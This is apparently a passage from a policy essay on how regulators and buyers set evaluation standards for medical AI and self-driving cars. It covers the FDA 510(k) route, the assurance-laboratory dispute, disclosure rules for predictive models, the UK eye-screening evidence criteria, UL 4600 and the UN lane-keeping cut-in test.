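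Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammogram readings with and without computer-aided detection software in a 2015 study of about 324,000 women. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The software marked cancers, but it marked so many harmless spots that radiologists had to dismiss most of its marks. A test of how well radiologists read mammograms with the software in ordinary use would have been a better basis for deciding whether to pay for it.

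This case shows that the FDA and Medicare relied on a poor measure, but not that the manufacturer talked them out of a better one. Large studies of ordinary use were impossible until clinics had bought the software.

### Approval by comparison with an older product

Companies bring nearly all medical AI in the United States to market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which judges a new product by comparing it with an older one. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the route, and in 2011 the institute's committee concluded that clearance does not establish that a device is safe and effective. It recommended replacing the route. The president of AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, said the conclusions did not deserve serious consideration, and the FDA also opposed abolishing the route.

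Supporters of the 510(k) say it lets companies improve products in small steps without repeating expensive trials. They add that the FDA can ask for performance data and that an older device's record is evidence. These arguments work well for a new version of a familiar scanner but less well for AI, because the safety record of software that follows fixed rules is little help in predicting how a trained model will fail. In 2023, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced the ancestry of cleared AI devices and found that more than a third descended from a device without AI.

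Comparing each new product with its predecessor can also lower the standard gradually. Suppose reviewers treat a product as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than two points below its predecessor's. If each new product is two points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 80% in five generations. A fixed minimum sensitivity prevents this, but someone has to choose it.

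The first company in a category has particular influence over that choice. In 2018 the FDA let Viz.ai sell software that alerts specialists to possible strokes, based partly on a test with 300 scans. Because the product had no predecessor, the FDA created a new category with its own requirements, and later companies could seek clearance by comparison with Viz.ai's product. In their public summaries, companies that sell software to flag urgent scans often state a goal of at least 80% sensitivity and specificity.

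That goal is not obviously lenient, but the larger problem is that each company meets it on cases that it or its contractor selected. In the Stockholm comparison, two cleared products found only 61% and 64% of brain bleeds. Some of those bleeds may have been harder to see than those in the companies' own tests. That possibility is a reason for regulators to specify the test cases as well as the score.

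The FDA has tried to discourage developers from comparing new devices with very old ones. In 2018 it said that almost a fifth of clearances relied on predecessors more than ten years old, and it considered publishing a list of the devices cleared this way. Commenters objected that age is a poor guide to safety, which was reasonable because a ten-year-old device can have an excellent safety record. Their comments led the agency to move away from an age limit, and in 2023 it drafted advice on choosing a good predecessor instead.

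The American Hospital Association (AHA) has a different complaint about the 510(k). It told the FDA in December 2025 that the route limits new uses of AI because a company with a new idea may have no older product to cite. The American College of Radiology also wants the approval routes updated, while AdvaMed considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

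### The dispute over assurance laboratories

In 2024 Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test health AI on data from many places, report results for different groups of patients and help hospitals monitor products after installation. Shah and one co-author, Michael Pencina of Duke, had also written the article with Youssef that called for recurring local checks. The laboratories could spare small hospitals some of the work of those checks.

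Several of the proposal's authors helped lead the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that planned to certify the laboratories. Its members include Google, Microsoft, large hospital systems and start-ups. Two other authors were federal officials, one from the FDA and one from the office that certifies health records software, and both had non-voting seats on CHAI's board.

Republican members of Congress objected that large firms would be policing their rivals. At a House hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks pointed out that Google and Microsoft were among CHAI's founders and that the Mayo Clinic, another founder, had many algorithms of its own. The two officials later gave up their board seats. The Trump administration's health department distanced itself from CHAI in 2025.

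CHAI replied that technology companies would not run the laboratories and that its members included small firms and patient groups. Its draft certification rules, published in October 2024, drew on an international standard for testing laboratories and required the laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

Disclosure is a weak safeguard if a hospital both sells AI and tests a competitor's AI. A ban on testing direct competitors would be stronger, though it would leave fewer qualified laboratories. Large members could also gain without running a laboratory, for example by supporting tests that only they could afford. These are good reasons to change the design, but the laboratories had hardly begun work when the dispute started, so there was no record of verdicts to check for bias.

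The American Heart Association's AI Assessment Lab, a smaller version of the idea, uses data from Obermeyer's company, Dandelion. Dandelion also helps companies develop health AI, so the lab may have to give a bad score to one of Dandelion's customers.

### The rule on facts about predictive models

Regulators can require a company to disclose how it tested a model but set no minimum score for the model to meet. In December 2023, the federal office that certifies health records software adopted such a rule, which covered products like the Epic sepsis model. From January 2025, a company with certified software had to give hospitals access to 31 facts about each predictive model it supplied. These included the model's intended use, the data behind it, its measured accuracy, and who had tested it externally and on what patients.

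The draft rule would have applied to any predictive model that the records software enabled or connected to, including models from other companies. Records companies argued that they could not vouch for products they had not built, and the final rule covered only models they supplied themselves.

Industry asked for a narrower rule in this case and got one. The companies had a good reason, since Epic may have no access to another developer's test results. But the change left a gap for hospitals that buy separate scan-reading software and connect it to their records. The office could not easily close that gap, because it certifies records software and has no direct power over most other developers.

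In December 2025 the same office proposed dropping the model-facts requirements, along with more than half of its certification criteria, to reduce the burden on companies. The change would save records companies work, but the Trump administration was cutting regulations in many fields, so lobbying is not the only plausible cause. The loss to hospitals depends on how many used the information. Hospitals that buy models from outside already know less about how they were made than hospitals that build their own, and without the rule they would have to ask for the information in their contracts.

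### What people asked the FDA to do about generative AI

The FDA is considering how to judge medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market yet uses the technology in a regulated way, so companies can try to shape the standard before anyone knows how their products perform in practice. The agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposed policy change.

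Testing every possible conversation with a generative AI medical device is impractical. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify. The company would first benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm that the device works with real patients and staff, though not always through a trial that follows new patients.

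In the paper, the FDA also asks whether independent third parties could run the benchmarks, keep the test data or judge the answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Adopting that idea would move medical AI much closer to the tests that NIST runs for face recognition. Another proposal would let the developer of a general-purpose model give the FDA information in confidence through a voluntary file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the company selling the device would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

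More than 500 comments arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The main groups had already stated many of their positions in earlier consultations, including one in 2025 on monitoring AI devices after sale:

| | Device makers and business groups | Hospitals and doctors | Patients and consumer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requirements | Rely mainly on existing rules | Add monitoring duties for developers | Make oversight stricter than it is now |
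| Responsibility for checks | Write standards together with industry | Developers should evaluate and monitor their products | Make the monitoring open to patients |
| Checks after sale | Only as much as the risk justifies | From periodic retesting to constant monitoring, depending on risk | Report updates, and count extra visits and distress |

The most detailed business argument is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber speaks for device makers, developers of general-purpose models and some health systems. It wants the tests to be developed with help from industry and standards bodies and, in the words of one heading, "Not by FDA Alone". It also objects to testing for general "competency", because a high score might suggest that a device has human-like abilities. It prefers tests of defined tasks, such as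 recognising when a patient needs more urgent care.

The Chamber is right that a task-based test is easier to interpret, and that the FDA should weigh both kinds of error, sending healthy people for care and failing to send sick ones. A test can be task-based and count both errors without letting companies choose the cases or see them in advance.

The Chamber's objection to the FDA's risk grid could have larger consequences. The grid would classify devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The Chamber accepts the grid as a guide to how much evidence a company needs, but says existing law should determine the approval route. That could keep the 510(k) route open to a fairly independent device if its maker found a suitable predecessor. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around them, a real problem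 with any grid.

Device makers had taken a similar position before. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked the FDA in a November 2025 letter to work closely with industry and avoid burdensome mandates (CTA (2025)). But AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to remain the lead regulator, as 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation* reports, partly because companies find it costly to satisfy several sets of rules.

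Hospitals and doctors also argue that developers know the technology best. Device makers use this expertise to claim a say in the rules, but hospitals cite it as a reason for developers to do more of the work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want developers held responsible because they see developers as best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This would save hospitals money and might reduce the lawsuits they face, but they also have a practical case, because many rural hospitals lack the staff to test AI.

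In the 2025 consultation, patients asked for measures that an accuracy test would leave out. MedTech Dive quotes Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, who wrote that patients experience an AI error as extra visits and tests and confusion about their care. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted companies to tell patients when AI affects their care and when a model changes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had asked for stricter requirements in 2024.

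MDMA argued in the same 2025 consultation that a locked model, which does not change by itself, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale. This is the industry's weakest argument, because a locked model is still subject to drift, and its maker may be the only party with enough customers to notice a rare fault.

The FDA has not yet proposed any rules, so the comments do not show that industry has weakened its approach. The first real evidence will be how the draft guidance handles the question about independent testers. If the FDA drops the question, its reasons will matter more than the number of companies that objected.

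### A standard set by a public buyer

England's eye-screening programme decides whether to use companies' software, so it does not have to ask them what evidence they would like to provide. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, will judge the software.

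The software must be tested on images that its developer did not use in training. The committee gives most weight to studies that include everyone screened in a fixed period, and it wants results by age, sex and ethnicity. It prefers tests that the developer does not run, and it finds comparisons of several products on the same images particularly informative.

Macdonald and colleagues describe how a company may, without cheating, report a better result than an outsider would. It may choose images because they are cheap and quick to obtain, or leave out photographs too poor to grade. An independent evaluator who includes every patient avoids both problems.

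The committee also looks at the whole screening service, so it wants evidence about referrals, costs and how graders behave, in addition to sensitivity and specificity. For example, a grader who trusts the software too much may send a healthy person to hospital and lengthen the queue for others. Where it would take too long to show directly that sight has been saved, the committee may accept a calculation based on what doctors already know about how the disease progresses.

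The committee recommends that companies talk to it early about the design of their trials and about changes in screening, such as new cameras. This lets the committee use the companies' knowledge while the decision stays with the buyer.

The terms set no single pass mark, so a company can't be sure in advance that its evidence will be enough. Several of the paper's authors, including Fajtl, Rudnicka and Tufail, also ran the London comparison of eight systems, so they were recommending the kind of study they do themselves. Some authors declared payments from drug companies or camera makers, but none declared any from the eight companies in the London test.

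The process has also been slow. The committee received a proposal to use AI in England in 2019. A 2021 review found enough evidence to consider some products safe and better value than human grading, but recommended more work on social and ethical questions. In April 2025 the English programme still relied entirely on human graders. If the estimated saving of £8 million to £10 million a year is right, four years of delay cost the health service £32 million to £40 million. The caution had some basis, because only three of the ten systems in the review had good-quality studies from the UK.

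Medicare could use its buying power in a similar way. Obermeyer wants it to create payments for useful AI without tying them to one company's product, and to specify with the FDA how accurate a product must be to qualify. The history of mammogram software shows why Medicare has to choose the right measure before it starts paying.

### Safety arguments and set manoeuvres

Self-driving standards follow two main approaches. One makes the company write a safety case, and the other makes the vehicle pass specified tests.

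UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the best-known standard of the first kind. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the initial draft, and a committee convened by Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, revised it. The committee included self-driving companies and their suppliers, as well as insurers, academics, government bodies and safety advocates. Koopman had co-founded a company that helped other companies with this kind of safety work, so he stood to gain if they adopted the standard. But he has also been a prominent critic of the self-driving industry.

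Under UL 4600, a company states its safety claims, supports them with evidence and explains why the evidence is enough. For example, it might claim that its car reliably detects pedestrians at night, then supply test results and records of failures. The standard lists many hazards, and the company must deal with them or justify leaving them out. An independent assessor then looks for gaps. This could help uncover a problem like the Cruise car's failure to detect a woman underneath it, which few people would have thought to include in a driving test.

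UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and requires no driving test. The developer proposes how much risk is acceptable, and its assessor can be an employee who is sufficiently independent of the design team. This gives developers considerable control, but it does not show that they weakened the standard. The flexibility also has a good technical reason, since a delivery robot and a motorway lorry could not sensibly take the same test.

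The UN's 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping shows the other approach. Government experts negotiated it, and associations of carmakers and suppliers took part in the drafting but had no vote. One requirement concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for it to react. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the result is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car does not have to avoid the crash if the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, or if its sideways movement was visible for less than 0.72 seconds.

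Anyone can check this pass mark and argue that it is too easy. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre challenged the regulation's model of a competent human driver in a similar way, by showing that a driver who anticipated danger could avoid more crashes. The UN later added the researchers' model to the regulation's guidance as an alternative. Outsiders usually can't challenge a UL 4600 safety case like this, because the company can keep it secret. However, a car that passes the regulation's cut-in test may still fail in a situation that no test covers.

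The newer rules combine the two approaches. By December 2026 the position was as follows:

| | What the company has to show | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | That the vehicle meets the ordinary federal safety standards. There is no federal driving test for automated systems, and UL 4600 is voluntary | The company, although NHTSA can investigate |
| United Kingdom | Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The government planned to start the full scheme in 2027 | The government |
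| UN rules adopted in June 2026 | A safety case, an audited safety system, and results from simulation, tracks and roads | Under type approval, the national authority |

The UN's June rules were not yet binding in early December, because a new regulation of this kind takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the countries concerned. The United States does not belong to the agreement that covers type approval. It belongs to a separate one, under which a country that votes for a global rule must consider adopting it but can decide not to.

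Britain's 2024 Act says that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. Ministers still have to make that phrase measurable, and they must consult industry, road users and safety groups on the principles for applying it. Companies could reasonably ask for a definition they can test, but one based on the average driver would let them meet a lower standard than the Act's.
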